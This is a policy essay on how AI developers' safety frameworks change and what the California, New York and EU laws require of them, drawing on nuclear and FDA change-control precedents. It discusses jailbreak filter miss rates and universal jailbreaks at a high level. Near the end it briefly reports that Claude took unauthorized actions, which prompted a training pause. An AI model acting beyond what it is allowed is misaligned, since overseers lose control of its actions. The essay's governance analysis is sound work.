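The February report describes a practice that comes closer. Before a significant change to its filters, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty to verify that the new version is robust. The bounty has no published pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how many successful attacks would make Anthropic keep the old filter. The automated system could help supply a pass mark, because Anthropic can run the same attacks against both versions. Anthropic would also need to add new attacks, or it might choose filters that stop only the familiar ones.

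A plan like this would work better for routine updates than for new models. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards that model will need. The FDA expects both kinds of detail from a device maker before approving a plan.

### An outside standard

A standard written by an outside body would stay the same when a developer revised its framework. Anthropic suggests that standards organisations or auditors might review developers' safety arguments until governments set up something stronger. It already uses a security scale developed by the research organisation RAND, recommending security roughly in line with level SL4 for its higher thresholds. If Anthropic changed this to SL3, anyone could see that it had loosened the recommendation without interpreting Anthropic's vocabulary.

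A minimum set by an outside standard reveals a decline in safety only when a developer falls below it. Suppose the standard requires filters to stop 90 per cent of attacks, and a developer's filters go from stopping 99 per cent to stopping 91 per cent. Nine times as many attacks now succeed, but the developer still meets the standard. The nuclear rule on radiation doses avoids this problem by measuring each increase from the plant's own current dose. To do the same, an AI standard would need a record of each developer's current performance.

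Without a common standard, developers can use each other's practices as a baseline. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. But competitors' practices can also get worse. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

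### A cheaper filter

Suppose a developer with the same commitments as Anthropic replaces its bioweapon filter with one that costs half as much to run. On a fixed set of harmful requests, its first filter missed 5 per cent, the current one misses 1 per cent, and the cheaper one misses 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic, since Anthropic reported in February that it had changed its filters repeatedly, "both to improve robustness and reduce costs".

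If the framework is the baseline, an outsider would see no change, because the developer has not edited the text. Someone who knew the miss rates could compare them with the text, but would get conflicting answers. The cheaper filter is more robust than the first one, so it satisfies the promise to do at least as well as the original set. But it is less robust than the current one, so it seems to break the promise to keep protections equally strong over time. The developer could reply that this second promise covers all its measures together, and that it now bans suspicious users faster.

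With the Risk Report as the baseline, an outsider would probably learn within about seven months that the filter had changed, provided the developer considered the change noteworthy. If the developer wrote as briefly as Anthropic did in February, its report would not show that the miss rate had tripled. An outsider could see that only if the developer published the rate in every report.

Even then, an outsider would not know how much the increase mattered. Anthropic expects that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to build a biological weapon. If the number were 24 and the filter's misses were random, an attacker who kept rephrasing each question until it got through would need about 2,400 attempts with the current filter and 800 with the cheaper one, and either would give the developer many chances to notice the attacker.

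But misses are often not random. A single jailbreak may work on every question, in which case the attacker needs only about 24 attempts. The cheaper filter might therefore be almost as safe as the old one if its extra misses are scattered, but far more dangerous if they all come from one weakness an attacker can reuse. The miss rate, like the pump's 700 gallons a minute, is hard to interpret without an analysis of what the safeguard has to achieve.

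Anthropic's analysis suggests a more useful measure. The company has said it expects highly effective jailbreaks that work across the whole subject to be publicly known on no more than one day in every five to ten. In February it knew of no such day for at least the previous six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its own testers and bounty hunters found. A developer could test the cheaper filter against this measure and treat the change as harmless if such jailbreaks were no easier to find and no slower to fix.

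### Using several documents together

An outsider could best judge the filter by using several of these documents together. The framework contains the promise not to weaken protections, and the Risk Report would show that the developer had replaced the filter. A safety case would explain why jailbreaks that work on every question matter more than scattered misses, and a published indicator would show whether such jailbreaks had become more common. Nuclear regulation likewise uses the licence, the FSAR and the regulator's safety evaluation for different purposes.

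A larger set of documents is also more likely to include some that contradict each other. The nuclear industry had this problem when its commitments were scattered through years of letters. A developer could reduce the problem by publishing a short index of the documents in force, with their versions and a rule for which one prevails in a conflict.

Documents can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Anthropic described the filters on its strongest models in May 2025 and again in February 2026, and throughout that time its contractors were using those models without the filters. A safety case written during that period would probably have relied on the same mistaken belief. Finding the gap required looking at the traffic itself. Anthropic's employees could do that, but nobody outside the company had a role like that of the nuclear inspectors who checked each plant's FSAR against its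 equipment.

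## Does any law make an AI safety framework an approved baseline?

None of the three main laws on frontier AI frameworks requires an authority to approve a developer's framework, but they do make it harder for the developer to ignore it. California can already fine a developer for departing from its framework, and New York will be able to from January 2027. The European Union collects frameworks and can fine developers that fail to manage serious risks.

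A law can require a developer to publish its framework, file it with an authority, or get it accepted. Filing freezes the text because the authority holds a dated copy that the developer cannot edit. Acceptance means that the authority has judged the text good enough. If a developer filed a framework that said only "We will test our models when we think it wise", the authority could prove ten years later exactly what the developer had written, but nobody would have decided that it was adequate. When the FDA authorises a device maker's plan for future changes, it both freezes the text and accepts it.

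| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish or file the framework? | Publish | Publish | File, and publish at least a summary where necessary |
| Must it record and justify changes? | Material ones, within 30 days | Material ones, within 30 days | Yes, in a changelog |
| Does anyone accept the text? | No | No | No |
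| What is the penalty for departing from it? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | None as such, but up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The law doesn't set a minimum for any of these, so two developers can both comply even if one chooses a capability threshold that its next model will cross and the other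 chooses one that no model will cross for years.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The legislature did not define "material", so the developer makes the first decision about any change between fixing a typo, which presumably isn't material, and deleting a threshold, which presumably is. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer, but this duty doesn't extend to defining "material".

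The developer has even more say over changes to models. It must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but it in effect writes its own screening criterion, because its own framework has to explain how it decides when a modification is substantial.

The 30-day period also leaves it unclear which version is the baseline. Suppose a framework requires an outside test before every release. The developer drops the requirement on June 1, releases an untested model on June 2, and publishes the new version with its reasons on June 30. On the day of the release, the published framework still required the test. The state could argue that this version was binding until the new one was published, and the developer could argue that it had already adopted the new one. The law also does not require developers to mark what they changed or keep old versions online,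 so outsiders need to save their own copies.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law has no such requirement. Audits would have helped show whether a framework matched the developer's practice, as inspections did for nuclear plants after Millstone, but not whether the framework's terms were good enough.

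### The first alleged violation

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law about five weeks after it took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards against deception, sabotage and similar behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

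OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

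A clarification is hard to tell apart from a revision when it appears alongside a model whose release it permits. If the old wording required the safeguards whenever cyber risk was high, OpenAI loosened its framework without amending it. If the wording allowed both readings, OpenAI chose the one that permitted the release. Only a court could settle which reading was right, and only if the Attorney General sued. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

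The accusation was still more serious than it would have been a year earlier, when OpenAI's framework was only a voluntary policy. Developers also have a reason to promise less when their frameworks are no longer purely voluntary.

### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the duties in California's law, including the 30-day rule, which again leaves "material" undefined. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

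The law requires slightly more of the text itself, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics. Since the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, the state could challenge a framework that devoted one vague sentence to capability thresholds. That would in effect reject the text for lack of detail. The state would have a much weaker basis for rejecting a framework that described poor safeguards in detail.

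In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. The statement does not include the developer's safety framework, so the filing will not give New York a dated official record of what the developer has promised to do.

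The new office can write regulations, including further reporting or publication requirements, so it might later ask developers to file their frameworks as well. For now, developers must send it summaries every three months of the risks from using their models internally, unless the office agrees to another schedule. That agreement is the closest it comes to accepting anything about a developer's risk management. In California, the developer can set the schedule itself.

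### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Anthropic said it intended to sign, OpenAI had already committed to signing, and Meta refused.

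According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories supply their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, so an outside authority has a copy of each. Signatories must also give the office a report on each covered model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer might implement the code's requirements, includes a review of the framework at least once a year and a changelog.

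The model report comes closer to a safety basis than anything in the American laws. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for its judgement has been "materially undermined", for example if further training has changed what the model can do.

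The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasoned similarly about the weaker pump, which had to leave the regulator's safety conclusion intact. For an AI model, the conclusion that must remain intact is the developer's own. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to agree with it before the developer releases the model.

Developers also have some room in how they describe the code's duties. In METR's example, a developer reassesses its most capable models at least every six months. One exception is for a model whose capabilities, "propensities" (what it tends to do) and "affordances" (such as the tools it can use) have not changed since the last report. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report, and its corresponding exception requires only that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If a company gave an unchanged model access to new tools, METR's exception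 would no longer apply, but OpenAI's might. OpenAI also has a separate rule for new uses that materially increase risk, which would cover the more serious cases.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can therefore act against a developer whose framework proves inadequate. But if the Commission doesn't object to a framework, that doesn't mean it has accepted it, because it may not have examined it closely. The Commission has endorsed the code as an adequate way to comply, but it has not made the same finding about each framework written under the code.

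### Which text does the law bind?

To judge a change under any of these laws, outsiders first have to find out which document the law covers. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a new document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, would meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which most commentators follow, would remain voluntary.

The two documents use their central term, "catastrophic risk," differently. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic explains that the term generally means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. In California's law, it covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if a frontier model contributes in certain ways. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people could therefore meet the law's definition but not the policy's.

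SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels in February 2026. But the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the company had designated a separate compliance framework as its legal framework. Changing the voluntary policy would not by itself have triggered the duty to publish a justification, though Anthropic explained the change anyway. In its December announcement, the company had praised the law for ensuring that developers could not later abandon their commitments "quietly". For Anthropic, that protection applies to the compliance framework, and to the better-known voluntary policy only where the two overlap.

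However, SB 53 still applies to statements in the policy, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake in a Risk Report isn't necessarily a violation.

OpenAI has made a similar split. Since May 2026, its Frontier Governance Framework has been its official framework under California's law. For the EU, the same document summarizes a fuller framework, and the public sees only the summary. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, so someone who wants to know what it has promised may have to consult all three texts.

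The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at the Critical level. It allows continued development where the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", and it mainly covers models that OpenAI has already deployed externally. If OpenAI removed the halt in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, it would be loosening a commitment, but it could argue that it had not modified its legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework.

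OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update to the legal document. Its legal department oversees the process, and two boards or committees within the group receive the updates "for oversight", but no one outside the group has to approve them.

Other developers have kept a single document. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google DeepMind has not introduced a separate compliance framework, and tentatively welcomes this as avoiding an unnecessary split. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with SB 53. Its June successor, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), also refers to following the EU code's safety chapter.

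A single document makes the baseline easier to identify, but keeping the legal document separate from the voluntary policy has some advantages. A developer can write ambitious goals into the voluntary policy without risking a fine for missing them, and it can draft the legal document in the terms that each law uses. Outsiders could manage with two documents if the developer stated which one contained each important promise and whether that promise was legally binding.

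### What the federal proposals would approve

American proposals for federal law would give the government more power over models than over frameworks. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the evaluator's capacity to keep up. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed.

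Bills in Congress would also allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None of the three main proposals had become law by December 4.

Approving a model could still produce a baseline if the regulator recorded the safeguards and analysis it relied on, because it could then compare later changes to the model with that record. A pass or fail alone would not be enough, because nobody could tell from it whether switching to a cheaper filter or giving the model new tools undermined the reasons for the approval.

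## Would a fixed baseline hold back safety practice?

Anthropic has defended its revisions on the grounds that it keeps learning better ways to measure and reduce risk, and that it does not want to hold itself back while less careful competitors go ahead. If either argument is right, holding a developer to an old text could make its models more dangerous.

### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed tests

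Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the October 2024 revision as "more flexible and nuanced". Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance partly because it was hard to get its board to approve tests that kept changing. In the changelog, it added that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that the old three-month schedule had pushed staff to run evaluations often instead of improving them. For similar reasons, Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with a description of what the safeguards had to achieve.

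A fixed baseline could commit a developer to an outdated test. If a policy names 50 biology questions and every new model answers them all a year later, the developer would have to keep running a test that can no longer tell a harmless model from a dangerous one. Anthropic has had a similar problem. By February 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

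The 2024 revision did not change the policy's aim, and Anthropic repeated its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels. The revision may also have removed less detail than it seemed to. A commenter in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the revision, thought the old policy had never specified any evaluation in full.

### Why it gave up the promise about acceptable risk

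Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, mostly for reasons other than better tests. It had hoped that governments and other developers would act on evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, but the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the safeguards that more capable models would need, citing RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

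Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It openly withdrew the promise instead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the rewrite, defends it in a personal capacity. He argues that a binding commitment helps only if the people writing it can foresee the future well enough to choose the right one. Otherwise, staff spend their time satisfying the letter of a rule that does little for safety. He thinks the old policy worked well for the filters against biological weapons, because many teams had to cooperate and a public goal gave them a reason to. He is less sure it worked well for security, where it led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, perhaps at the expense of routine protections that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

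Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that milder consequences should make it easier to report risks candidly. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, possibly for years. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Anthropic's November finding that it had met its automated-research threshold fits his prediction, because by then meeting it no longer meant an automatic pause.

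GovAI initially reacted negatively to the rewrite of Anthropic's policy but later came to accept it. It thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind when it had to do so, keep the promise but use the policy's exception for dangerous competitors, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk. GovAI preferred dropping the promise because it thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. The exception had also become broader. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the next version covered any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

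GovAI still worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. It also thought that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

### What the broken promise cost

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but objects that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some safety-minded people took jobs there partly because of it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, accepts that the early text and his colleagues' statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

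Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thinks a company should face consequences for breaking its promises, even if breaking them was the right decision. These views are compatible, and they explain much of the disagreement. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz thinks people's anger at broken commitments was the enforcement mechanism. If critics agreed to judge every revision only on its merits, a developer would lose little by breaking its commitments.

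They also draw opposite lessons from how regulation develops. Karnofsky observes that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz replies that this is a reason for companies to commit to more.

A withdrawn promise can still serve as a baseline. Anyone can compare Anthropic's current policy with version 2.2, and the comparison is as informative as it was before the company withdrew the promise. But without a regulator, an unfavourable comparison mainly harms the developer's reputation, and it does less harm if people no longer expect developers to keep their promises.

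Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Since then the company has shown some restraint that no written commitment required. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it stopped parts of its work after cybersecurity incidents and resumed most of them under new safeguards. In November it went further by delaying its next model and pausing general releases. It is debatable whether that is long or costly enough to meet Mowshowitz's condition, but it does show that a company with a flexible policy can still act. However, in the essay announcing the delay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so critics can fairly doubt how far this restraint would go.

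### Fixing the aim and leaving the means open

A baseline does not forbid change, so the need for flexibility is a weaker argument against one than it first appears. Nuclear operators regularly alter their plants and compare each alteration with the safety analysis report. Karnofsky objects to a commitment that would stop the company, but he rather likes having to explain changes. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, he noticed that staff who wanted to alter the filters often remarked that they would have to justify it in the next update. This mild form of change control discouraged risky changes without ruling any out, and by his account it helped.

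Because tests improve, a developer has reason not to write a particular test into a policy that is hard to amend. But a better biology test gives no reason to accept more biological risk. The developer could keep its safety aim fixed and replace the tests as often as it liked, much as a drug company can keep the moisture limit for a powder fixed and vary the drying time.

Deciding what counts as the aim is harder, because an aim can also be a means to something broader. A biology test measures whether a model has reached a threshold, the threshold marks when filters are needed, and the filters are meant to keep catastrophic risk low. A security engineer may see preventing the theft of model weights as an aim, but Karnofsky treats it as one possible means, and perhaps not the best. The most general statements also last longest and are the hardest to check. Anyone can read the score on a named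 test, which may be obsolete in a year, but an outsider cannot tell whether a developer has met a requirement that never goes out of date, such as "keep risk acceptable".

A developer therefore needs to set a baseline between its aim and its tests, such as a limit on how often attackers may find a jailbreak that works on every question, and to explain how that baseline relates to both. It may still choose the wrong baseline. Karnofsky's experience with security is a good reason to make that choice revisable, but the developer should still write it down.

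Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a related worry about abandoning thresholds that work like tripwires. Danger might then increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Comparing each Risk Report with a fixed earlier one would help much more with this than comparing it only with the one before.

The argument from competition, by contrast, does count against the aim. If a developer believes that pausing while others continue would leave the least careful companies in charge, it has a reason not to promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever happens. But that isn't a reason against recording how much risk it accepts now and reporting when it accepts more.

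### Can a recorded route keep up?

The usual way to handle changing knowledge is to let the organisation revise its baseline through a recorded process. For frameworks, this would address the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change reflects new knowledge or a weaker commitment. In both cases, outsiders see only that a requirement has disappeared.

When a developer changes a test, a useful record would include the old version, the new version, the reason for the switch, and results from both. Suppose a developer's last model scored 70 on the old test, and its next model scores 40 on a new one. The drop could come from the model or from the test. If the developer runs both tests on both models, it might find that the last model scores 70 on the old test and 25 on the new one, while the next model scores 85 and 40. Readers can then see that the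 next model is more capable and the new test is harder.

The board could approve the conditions for replacing a test rather than approve each test, as the FDA does when it accepts a device maker's plan for future changes. Formal revision may also be fast enough. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes to the text, and between February 24 and July 8, 2026, the company rewrote the policy and then amended it four times, roughly four to six weeks apart. Larger changes take longer. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite about a year before Anthropic adopted it.

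The harder problem is that a developer may not know in time that anything needs revising. Anthropic warned prospective investors on October 26, 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later, according to Zinner, it added that this had already happened. A change procedure starts when somebody notices a change. If a laboratory trial takes longer than the gap between models, it cannot provide the evidence for a new baseline before the next model arrives.

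Pre-approved ranges have a similar limit, because they cover only foreseen changes. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models were essentially chat interfaces. A plan for replacing the filters on a chat service would have been of little use for models that browse the web and run code on their own.

The route also has to be the one people use. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had disclosed it in a securities filing instead. Someone who followed only the policy's changelog would have missed one of the most important decisions Anthropic had made under the policy.

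Under the drug-labeling rule, a company may strengthen a warning before review but must wait for review to weaken one. A similar rule for AI developers could partly solve the problem, since a newly discovered danger usually calls for more caution. It would need an exception for when the old safeguard is itself the problem, such as a security tool that attackers have learned to exploit. The developer could replace that safeguard immediately and give its reasons within a few days.

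### The incentive to write vaguely

Exact promises make it easy to see when a developer has fallen short, as when Anthropic ran evaluations behind schedule in 2024, and penalties such as California's make falling short more costly. If critics and regulators can act only on exact statements, developers benefit from making fewer of them.

Anthropic's history offers some evidence of this. After its 2024 review found several lapses, it relaxed or removed some of the terms that had exposed them. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It activated its ASL-3 protections that May, so the commitment would have come due around then. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had earlier cited a similar commitment as proof that the policy's conditions for pausing were clear.

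Each step also has an innocent explanation. Anthropic said that rushing tests made them worse, and that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels. Thomas, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through", and the current policy defines some terms more exactly than they did.

Anthropic gives firm dates for reports, which it can publish whatever its competitors do. It also gives dates and measures of success for its Roadmap goals, but these goals are not binding. It is least exact about how safe a dangerous model must be. A company that wanted to avoid breaking its promises would write this way, whether it feared criticism or had honestly concluded that it could not promise more, and the text cannot show which reason applies to Anthropic.

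One remedy is a law or code that makes every framework state how often the developer tests its models, what result counts as crossing a threshold, and what share of attacks its filters must stop. New York's requirement to describe these matters "in detail" is a step towards this. Such a rule would prevent vague commitments but not weak ones, because a developer could comply by promising to test its models every three years. Somebody would still have to set minimum standards or judge whether each developer's numbers were strict enough.

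Developers would also have less reason to use vague wording if it could be held against them. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If they did the same with frameworks, OpenAI could not have gained from the disputed phrase about autonomy in its cybersecurity safeguards. Regulators could be lenient about small lapses that a developer finds and reports itself, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was with errors in safety analysis reports. A developer would then risk less by making exact promises.

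GovAI suggests commitments that competition gives a company little reason to avoid, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These commitments are cheap and easy to check, but meeting them doesn't directly show how safe the models are.

Outside evaluators could make the text less important. Amodei wants legislation to require evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, after committing to give them access like an employee's. An embedded evaluator can compare this month's safeguards with last month's even if the company promised neither. How much the public learns depends on what the evaluator may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their highest-level conclusions about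 risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.
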